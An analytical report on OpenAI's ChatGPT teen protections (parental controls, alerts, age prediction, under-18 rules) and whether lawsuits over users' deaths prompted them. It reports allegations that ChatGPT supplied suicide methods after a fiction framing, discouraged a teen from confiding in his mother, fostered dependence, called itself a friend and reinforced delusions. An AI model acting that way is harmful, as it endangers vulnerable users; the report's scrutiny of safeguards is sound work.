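A company that knows a user's age can offer younger users a more careful version instead of excluding them, as OpenAI says it does. How much this helps depends on how well that version works. In October 2026 Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", reporting that in its tests the product failed to alert parents during conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. According to Arntz, OpenAI disputed the findings and said its alerts cover limited situations. The warning that teenagers would move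 elsewhere is also a weaker objection to a law than to a lawsuit, because a law can also bind OpenAI's competitors.

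## What OpenAI changed between the first lawsuit and the rollout, and why

Much of ChatGPT for Teens dates from the five months between the Raines' lawsuit, filed on 26 August 2025, and the rollout of age prediction on 20 January 2026. In that time OpenAI introduced parental controls, set up a council of experts and wrote separate rules for how ChatGPT should answer minors. It is hard to tell from outside whether OpenAI did this because of the lawsuits, because it was also planning to allow sexual content for adults, and states were passing laws on chatbots.

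### The first promises

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines filed their suit, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It had planned to write more about users in distress after its next major update, but did so sooner because of "recent heartbreaking cases". Edwards (2025) reports in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* that the post followed New York Times coverage of the suit.

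The post announced no immediate change to ChatGPT. OpenAI described the safeguards it already had, including software that blocks rule-breaking replies, with stricter limits for minors. It admitted that this software sometimes let harmful material through, usually because it rated the material as less serious than it was. OpenAI wrote that it did not report users at risk of self-harm to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. It promised parental controls "soon" but did not mention estimating users' ages.

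A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI previewed its plans for the next 120 days, through the end of the year. It promised parental controls within a month. It also planned to send conversations that showed acute distress to its "reasoning" models, which spend longer on a problem before replying. In OpenAI's tests, these models had followed safety rules more consistently. The company still did not mention estimating ages.

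### The announcements of 16 September

The FTC announced its orders on 11 September. Five days later, Matthew Raine testified at a Senate hearing on chatbots. OpenAI announced its plan for age prediction hours before the hearing, according to a Bloomberg column by Olson (2025).

In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers. For example, he wrote that ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, but should not discuss suicide with a teenager, even for creative writing. When OpenAI was unsure of a user's age, it would apply the rules for minors, and in some cases or countries it might ask for an identity document.

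Altman also promised that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of a user under 18 who had suicidal thoughts. If it could not reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities. Three weeks earlier the company had written that it did not refer such cases to the police, so the promise reversed its position for minors.

These were plans. In a second post that day, OpenAI wrote that it was "building toward" age prediction as a long-term system and that parental controls would be the most reliable option for families in the meantime.

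### What the parental controls do

OpenAI released the controls on 29 September and described them in *Introducing parental controls* (2025). A parent and a teenager can link their accounts if the teenager agrees. ChatGPT then filters much the same sensitive content that age prediction would later restrict. Only the parent can switch this filter off. Parents can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, keep their child's conversations out of OpenAI's training data, and turn off memory, one of the features the Raines blame for Adam's dependence.

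The controls include alerts to parents. If OpenAI's software detects signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out.

Altman had written about alerting the parents of users under 18 in general, but the alerts go only to parents who have linked their accounts. OpenAI presumably has no contact details for most other parents, and estimating a user's age does not identify the user's parents.

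The controls are also easy to avoid. A teenager can open another account with a different email address or use ChatGPT without logging in, according to Consumer Reports. It quoted Stephen Balkam of the Family Online Safety Institute, who called the changes "a kind of retrofitting". OpenAI notifies a parent if a teenager unlinks an account, but that does not help if the teenager uses another one. Age prediction could in principle catch the second account because it does not need anyone's cooperation.

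### A test of the alerts

The most detailed independent test came a year later, in October 2026, from the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The Institute is part of Common Sense Media, which had advised OpenAI on the controls. Its staff posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account, and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but none of the parents' accounts received an alert.

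In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, an inside account of the Institute's work, Fowler (2026) reports that one tester, posing as a 13-year-old, wrote for 15 minutes about harming herself. Other conversations lasted up to an hour. The testers received four alerts in all, only on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

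OpenAI offered a different explanation, telling reporters that much of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete", according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). After the tests, it disclosed that its systems can take several hours to activate on a newly linked account. That delay would fit the main result equally well, because an account with weeks of history is also long past it. Fowler answers that the testers also saw failures well beyond that window. If so, the delay cannot be the whole explanation. A clearer test would link new accounts, wait several days, and only then send the first worrying message.

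Even if OpenAI is right, the delay is a weakness. A parent who links accounts because a child seems to be in trouble may get no warning that night, and OpenAI did not mention a delay when it launched the controls.

ABC News notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies. That gives it little reason to be harsh on OpenAI, although it also campaigns for stricter protections. The Institute tested the product after OpenAI had changed it, so the test does not show how well the alerts worked in autumn 2025.

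### The council, the Blueprint and the under-18 principles

On 14 October 2025, a day after California's governor signed SB 243, OpenAI named its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). None of the eight members was a suicide-prevention expert, according to *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* (Belanger, 2025). The members included researchers on children's use of technology and on digital treatment for depression. The council advises OpenAI, which makes the decisions. Before formally creating the council, OpenAI had asked some of the members which parental controls to build first and how to word the alerts.

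A change for users of all ages followed on 27 October, five days after the Raines amended their complaint. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had updated ChatGPT's main model with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and that the update reduced replies that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65 to 80%. OpenAI set the standard and measured the results itself, so the figure depends on its own idea of a good reply. The update was more relevant to most of the death suits than any measure for teenagers, because most of the users who had died were adults.

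OpenAI published its *Introducing the Teen Safety Blueprint* (2025) on 6 November, the day lawyers filed the seven further suits. OpenAI addressed the Blueprint mainly to lawmakers, as a starting point for rules on teenagers and AI. The announcement listed safeguards OpenAI had already launched or was building, and added no new feature. OpenAI wrote, "We aren't waiting for regulation to catch up". Axios based its *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025) on an advance copy, so the Blueprint can hardly have been a response to complaints filed the same day. Axios connected it to the earlier litigation, to state bills and to a Senate bill that would ban chatbots for minors.

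On 18 December 2025, in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its written rules for ChatGPT. The Raines had attacked those rules in their amended complaint. The update came three weeks after OpenAI filed its answer to their suit and two weeks before SB 243 was due to take effect. Under the new principles, the model should put a teenager's safety first even when it conflicts with other goals. It should also encourage offline relationships and take extra care with self-harm, eating disorders, drugs and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

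The principles describe how OpenAI wants ChatGPT to behave, which may differ from how it does behave. The Institute's 2026 tests give some indication of the difference. Its clinical reviewers picked out prompts that called for a crisis resource, and Fowler reports that ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its replies to these prompts before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens and 23% afterwards. But it encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often after the launch.

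OpenAI wrote in its December post that it was already "in the early stages" of rolling out age prediction on consumer accounts, so the system was presumably running on some of them a month before the 20 January announcement that CNBC and others covered.

### The plan for adult content

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow sexually explicit conversations for adults. He wrote that OpenAI was confident it could keep minors out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which drew on Financial Times reporting. OpenAI planned to launch the feature in December, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026, and in March shelved it indefinitely.

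The Next Web reports that engineers struggled to make models trained to avoid sexual material produce it reliably without also producing illegal scenarios. It also reports that some employees doubted that adult mode suited OpenAI's mission, and that some investors saw too little profit in it to justify the risk to the company's reputation. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the company's council on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan, with one member warning of a "sexy suicide coach".

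Errors in age prediction were part of the problem. The Decoder reported that the system took minors for adults in about 12% of cases, and The Next Web gave an overall error rate of about 10%. Mistaking a minor for an adult matters more if the adult version contains explicit material.

OpenAI said it would first study the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

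### Whether legal pressure produced age prediction

The public evidence is stronger that legal pressure led OpenAI to announce age prediction earlier than that it led OpenAI to build the feature or to build it faster.

OpenAI came closest to acknowledging an influence on 26 August, when it wrote that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in a crisis had led it to publish sooner than planned. It was explaining the timing of that post, which contained no plan for age prediction, and it did not mention a lawsuit. Adam Raine's death, the news coverage of it and his parents' suit all became public at about the same time, and any of them might have influenced the company. In its two posts of 16 September, OpenAI did not mention the Raines, the FTC or the Senate hearing.

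OpenAI left age prediction out of its plans for teenagers on 26 August and 2 September but included it on 16 September. The FTC had issued its orders, which included questions about age checks, five days earlier. That is very little time to devise an age-prediction system, but it is enough to decide to announce one. OpenAI probably also had the senators in mind, because the announcement came so close to the hearing.

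Regulators were also talking to OpenAI directly. OpenAI wrote on 16 September that it had spent two weeks expanding its conversations with experts, advocacy groups and policymakers. It later named the attorneys general of California and Delaware among the officials who had helped inform its parental controls. Both attorneys general were then reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure its business, so the company had reason to satisfy them regardless of the families' suits.

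Many journalists at the time linked OpenAI's safety changes to the lawsuits or the FTC inquiry. Belanger wrote that OpenAI had been "scrambling" to make ChatGPT safer ever since the Raines sued. AP (2025) discussed the parental controls in the context of teenagers' deaths and the FTC inquiry, and Curry (2025), in *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*, presented the December principles in the same way. These journalists seem to have relied on the same public sequence of events, so their agreement adds little evidence for the link.

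OpenAI's changes also resemble some of what the Raines asked the court to order. Within five weeks of the suit, ChatGPT had parental controls and a way to alert parents. OpenAI did not adopt the family's stricter demands, such as automatically ending conversations about suicide methods. The resemblance is weak evidence that the lawsuit prompted the changes, because campaigners had asked social media companies for parental controls and age checks for years. Platformer's *ChatGPT adds parental controls* described OpenAI as "speedrunning the regulatory backlash" that those companies had faced. OpenAI would have made similar changes if it had copied those companies' usual remedies.

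The Raines alleged that Adam got dangerous information from ChatGPT after he said his question was for fiction. Three weeks later, Altman used fiction about suicide as his example of something ChatGPT should help adults write but refuse to write for teenagers. He may have taken the example from the complaint, though people had long used requests for fiction to get round chatbots' rules.

The adult-content plan is the best-documented alternative explanation. In the post of 16 September, a month before the plan was publicly announced, Altman wrote that an adult who asked ChatGPT for flirtatious talk should get it, and that OpenAI's internal phrase for this was "Treat our adult users like adults". The company used almost the same words in its rollout post in January, and nine days later it wrote that it had introduced age prediction to support a version for adults. OpenAI has never linked age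 prediction to the lawsuits as directly.

Events after March 2026 suggest that adult content was not OpenAI's only reason for building age prediction. The company shelved its plan for adult content but kept age prediction, and in August it made the system one of two ways into ChatGPT for Teens. By then, though, it faced more lawsuits and new state laws, so its reasons for keeping the system may differ from its reasons for building it.

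State laws only partly explain OpenAI's changes. SB 243 was still a bill when OpenAI announced its plan, and it did not require companies to estimate users' ages. But it may help explain why the company published its under-18 principles and began the rollout around the end of 2025, shortly before the law took effect.

OpenAI also says that some of the work began before the Raines sued. On 2 September, a week after the suit, it wrote that it had started building tools for families and convening its council "earlier this year". This is plausible, since a council and a set of account controls take time to organise. But OpenAI had an interest in showing that it was not merely reacting to the suit, and "earlier this year" could mean any time before September. These statements concern parental controls and expert advice, and OpenAI did not say when it began working on age prediction.

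Public and legal pressure probably affected when OpenAI announced its safeguards and how urgently it worked on them. The evidence does not establish that the lawsuits led OpenAI to develop age prediction, because the company had a commercial reason to separate adults from minors and stated it from the start.

### What evidence would decide the matter

OpenAI's internal records from before 26 August 2025 would be the most useful. A budget or project plan for age prediction from that spring would show that the work began before the first suit, while an instruction issued in the days after the filing to start the work would suggest that it began afterward. Presentations to executives might compare the expected revenue from adult content with the legal risk of treating teenagers as adults. OpenAI's answers to the FTC's questions about age checks could also help.

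The families' lawyers can ask for such records. California's rule on safety measures taken after an accident limits what a jury may hear, but it generally does not stop plaintiffs from obtaining documents about those measures. The families will probably not see everything, because the law usually protects a company's confidential discussions with its lawyers, and OpenAI may have weighed the lawsuits most openly in those discussions.

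As of early December 2026, no internal document explaining OpenAI's decision to build age prediction appears to be public. The closest available evidence is a financial document from March 2026, two months after the rollout, in which OpenAI told investors that the lawsuits over users' deaths were among the top risks to its business, The Next Web reported. This shows that the company took the suits seriously by then, but not what its executives were thinking in September 2025.

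## How age prediction works, and whether it would have reached the users in the lawsuits

Age prediction can protect a teenager only if the software classifies the account correctly and ChatGPT then behaves differently. OpenAI has outlined how the software classifies accounts, but it has published no figures on how often the software is right.

### The signals and the estimate

Users who give an age from 13 to 17 when they sign up get the version for minors. For other users, a machine-learning model estimates whether the account belongs to someone under 18. In its January 2026 announcement, OpenAI named four kinds of signal the model uses: the stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, and patterns of use over time.

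OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page from November 2026, also mentions the general topics a user discusses. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and switches it on automatically* (2026), a weak second-hand source, reports that OpenAI reads more than 2,000 signals.

None of these signals reveals a user's age by itself. Someone who asks about algebra on weekday afternoons could be a pupil, a parent helping with homework or a tutor. The model has to combine many signals, and OpenAI has not disclosed how the model weights them or what examples it was trained on.

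OpenAI may move an account from the adult version of ChatGPT to ChatGPT for Teens if new activity suggests that the user is under 18, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth. The account stays active, and the user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age.

OpenAI says it defaults to "a safer experience" when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. It has not said how confident it must be before it treats a user as an adult.

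### What changes for a user classified as a minor

In January, users classified as under 18 received the content restrictions listed in OpenAI's announcement. Since August, they have received the full ChatGPT for Teens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), this version has break reminders and extra protections in areas such as self-harm, violence, eating disorders and dangerous activities. ChatGPT should also not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. An OpenAI executive said it should not call itself a friend either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* (2026).

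The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes the product as settings, instructions and filters that OpenAI turns on for some accounts. It is not a separate model, so a weakness in the underlying model can affect teenagers too.

### How an adult regains full access

An adult in the teenage version can verify their age through Persona. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, OpenAI was using another company, Yoti, for age verification in October 2025, before the rollout.

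In January OpenAI promised that misclassified users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. By November, according to its help page, adults whom a new age estimate had moved out of the adult version could verify their age at any time, but other users had to check whether the option was available for their account.

Once Persona confirms that a user is an adult, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. This prevents adults from being repeatedly mistaken for minors, but a 15-year-old who persuaded an older sibling to take the selfie might also avoid any further age prediction.

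### The rollout in the European Union

OpenAI said in January that age prediction would reach the European Union "in the coming weeks". OpenAI's *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots*, written after the system had launched elsewhere, still promised it "soon". OpenAI does not appear to have announced when the European rollout began. The Next Web described the August launch of ChatGPT for Teens as global, and by November the help page included special instructions for Italy, where Persona may ask for both a selfie and an identity document. The system has therefore probably reached at least part of the EU.

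### The reported error rates

The only public figure for how many minors the system misses comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point mistaken minors for adults about 12% of the time. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* repeat the Journal's figure, so they do not independently confirm it. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof.

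Both outlets also reported that about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week. An error rate of 12% would leave about 12 million of them in the adult version. The rate may have changed since, because OpenAI has continued to adjust the system.

It is also unclear whether the 12% error rate covers teenagers who gave their real age. If it does, the system may be much worse at identifying those who lied. For example, if 60 of every 100 minors gave their real age and the system classified all of them correctly, the 12 it missed would all be among the other 40. The error rate would then be 30% for the teenagers who most need age prediction.

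The Next Web's report on the end of the adult-content plan gave an overall error rate of about 10%. This figure is of little use without separate rates for minors and adults. If one user in ten is a minor, software that classified everyone as an adult would have the same error rate while missing every minor.

There appears to be no public figure for how often the system mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that it had put some adults in the teenage version of ChatGPT, and that some users thought having to prove their age invaded their privacy.

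In August 2026, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that OpenAI still had not published either rate, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. OpenAI has also not published how many users it classifies as minors, how long this usually takes, or how many later return to the adult version.

### An outside test

The Youth AI Safety Institute, which found serious failures when it tested parental alerts, also tested age prediction. Its staff registered accounts as 19-year-olds and then wrote like younger teenagers. Over a week they sent roughly 1,000 messages about topics like starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, Fowler reports. OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teenage version. The testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in a reply, but the accounts remained in the adult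 version.

The test used a few artificial accounts, so it cannot give an error rate. The accounts had little history, and adults posing as teenagers may be active at different hours from real teenagers. The system might have moved the accounts after more time.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise of a safer default when a user's age is in doubt. If someone with a new account claims to be 19 and then repeatedly writes that they are 13, their age seems clearly in doubt. The system either does not use such statements, gives them too little weight, or acts on them too slowly to help someone in a crisis that week.

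The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights had called for outside audits of age prediction before the rollout. No such audit appears to have been published by early December 2026. An auditor would need a large sample of real accounts, independent evidence of each user's age, and OpenAI's classification of each account, but the Institute had only its own test accounts.

### An example with 1,000 accounts

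Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors. This is close to the reported proportion, since 100 million minors would be about a tenth of the more than one billion weekly users OpenAI claimed in September 2026. Suppose also that the system misses 12% of minors, as the Journal reported, and wrongly flags 10% of adults. The 10% figure is an assumption.

The system would flag 88 of the 100 minors and miss 12. It would also flag 90 of the 900 adults, so only about 49% of the 178 flagged accounts would belong to minors. That share is low, even though the system classifies most minors and most adults correctly, because there are nine times as many adults as minors.

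OpenAI can change this balance by moving the threshold, the score above which the system treats an account as a minor's. The middle row of the table below repeats the example, and the error rates in the other rows are assumptions.

| Threshold | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | All flagged accounts | Share of flagged accounts that are minors' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 275 | 35% |
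| Middle | 12 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 178 | 49% |
| High | 30 of 100 | 27 of 900 | 97 | 72% |

Lowering the threshold from the middle setting would protect seven more minors and restrict 90 more adults, or about 13 adults for each extra minor. Raising it would restrict 63 fewer adults but leave 18 more minors in the adult version.

One error is also easier to correct than the other. An adult who loses access has a reason to complain and can usually regain it by taking a selfie. A teenager who gets the adult version may be glad of it, and a parent may never find out. This is an argument for a low threshold for treating users as minors, although some adults will not want to send Persona their face or an identity document. A low threshold would also better fit OpenAI's promise of a safer default.

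### The three minors in the lawsuits

For Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey, who died before the rollout, whether age prediction would have identified them is hypothetical.

Adam's parents say ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16. The age he gave when he signed up is unclear. If he gave his real age, OpenAI did not need to predict it. If he claimed to be an adult, months of questions about geometry, university and California's rules for teenage drivers would have been strong hints that he was a minor. Age prediction would probably have identified him, but the memory entry alone might not have been enough. In the Institute's test, an account stayed in the adult version even though ChatGPT acknowledged that the user was 13.

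Less is public about how Amaurie used ChatGPT or what age his account showed. He was 17, which would have made him harder to identify as a minor from his activity, because a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old in the same school year may ask about the same homework at the same hours.

Of the three cases, Mathias Habib's is the closest to a real test of age prediction, because he died after the rollout began. OpenAI named only the EU as a region where the rollout would come later, so the system should have been reaching users in Lebanon. Nothing public shows how OpenAI had classified his account, though the company's records should. If OpenAI had classified him as an adult, age prediction failed or had not yet reached him. If it had classified him as a minor, his family's allegations concern the version of ChatGPT meant to protect minors.

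His conversations may also have been hard to classify by age. Schoolwork suggests a teenager, but a long discussion of Stoic philosophy could come from an adult.

### Whether the protections cover what the families allege

Most of the conduct alleged in the minors' cases now conflicts with OpenAI's rules for users under 18, and some of it already conflicted with the rules for all users.

| Alleged failure | OpenAI's measure for minors | What remains |
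|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT supplied information about suicide methods. | Stricter protections on self-harm | The general rules already barred the model from enabling self-harm. |
| It answered Adam after he described his question as fiction. | Altman's promise not to discuss suicide with teenagers, even for creative writing | ChatGPT must recognise the request in a long conversation. |
| It discouraged Adam from confiding in his mother. | Principles that favour offline relationships and extra care with secrets | The principles describe intended behaviour. |
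| It presented itself as Adam's friend. | The August 2026 rule against calling itself a friend | Testers still received friend-like replies. |
| It romanticised ancient deaths to Mathias. | Restrictions on depictions of self-harm | A filter could mistake such replies for history or philosophy. |
| Nobody warned the parents. | Alerts about signs of acute distress | Only parents with linked accounts receive them. |
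| ChatGPT did not end the conversations. | Break reminders and optional quiet hours | Neither ends a conversation because of its subject. |

The first row shows the main limit of age prediction in these cases. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Identifying a user as a minor does not by itself fix this, because a stricter instruction may fail in the same way.

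Tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute suggest how well the rules worked on accounts that OpenAI had already classified as belonging to minors. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific medical or mental health professional, or a general medical resource. The Institute reports that after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, the chatbot offered none of these in more than one in four such cases. Referrals to a specific professional fell from 68% to 58%, according to Fowler.

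The new version may not have caused the decline, because OpenAI could also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests. Some protections did work. For instance, ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play, but that is not the three families' main complaint.

When a tester wrote that friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." This is much milder than its replies to Adam, but it still seems to conflict with the aim of discouraging dependence.

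### Whether an alert might have reached a parent in time

Of the measures for minors, parental alerts differ most from what Adam's and Mathias's families describe, because they bring in another person. In November 2025, Common Sense Media found that alerts took from 24 to more than 48 hours and sometimes never came, according to Engadget. In the Institute's tests the next summer, one account produced two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first message that showed a crisis. After the August launch, two alerts came within an hour, which is OpenAI's target, but new accounts still produced none.

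Adam's account had months of history, which makes it more like the test accounts that did produce alerts. By about a week before his death, he had told ChatGPT about all four of his earlier suicide attempts. An alert prompted by one of those messages could have reached his parents in time, even if it took three days. An alert about his last night might have come too late. Any alert would also have required Adam to agree to link his account to a parent's, and age prediction cannot create that link.

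Mathias's father would have faced the same condition. The family also alleges that ChatGPT did not alert emergency services. The public record does not show whether OpenAI had put Altman's promise about contacting the authorities into practice in Lebanon by April 2026.

### The adults

If age prediction had worked perfectly, it would have left every adult user in the lawsuits in the adult version of ChatGPT, including Sam Nelson, who was 19, and Zane Shamblin, who was 23. The system could have restricted their accounts only by mistaking them for minors. That mistake might have led ChatGPT to give Nelson more cautious answers about drugs, but his family could hardly rely on the system making it.

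Separating the age groups could even lead to looser rules for adults. Altman, for example, would allow fiction about suicide for them. If a suicidal adult says they are asking for the sake of a story, confirming their age doesn't show whether that is true.

Which safeguards would help adults depends on what their families allege. In cases such as Shamblin's, ChatGPT would have to recognise growing danger across a long conversation, stop approving of suicide and refuse practical help whatever reason the user gives. His parents also want it to end conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI has avoided doing so because it considers this too jarring for users. Connecting the user to a trained person might meet both concerns, if someone is actually available.

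Joshua Enneking's mother complains that nobody acted on her son's plans. A useful response would be urgent review by trained staff, with clear rules for when OpenAI contacts a crisis service or the authorities. The company could also let adults name a trusted person to contact in an emergency. These measures would reduce users' privacy, though adults who had named a contact would at least have agreed to part of that loss. False alarms could also bring police to the homes of people in no danger.

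For Joseph Ceccanti and Stein-Erik Soelberg, the relevant safeguard is a model that does not reinforce delusions. OpenAI would need to test for this in conversations lasting weeks, because a model can respond sensibly to a strange claim the first time and still agree with it after many repetitions. For Nelson, the relevant safeguard is reliable limits on dangerous advice about drugs. OpenAI's October 2025 update for users in distress was aimed at some of these problems.

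OpenAI could also give adults some of the teenage protections. Rules against encouraging emotional dependence would probably restrict most adults very little, while a ban on all fiction about suicide would restrict novelists and their readers more. The company has less need to know a user's age when a protection barely affects adults.

The attacker in the Tumbler Ridge cases was 18 at the time of the shooting, but she may have been 17 when OpenAI closed her account eight months earlier. The Next Web reported that in July 2026 OpenAI began alerting linked parents when teenagers break its rules on violent threats. An alert in her case would have depended on her age at the time and on whether her account was linked to a parent's. The families' allegations point to two other safeguards, which are telling the police and preventing people whose accounts OpenAI has closed from opening new ones.
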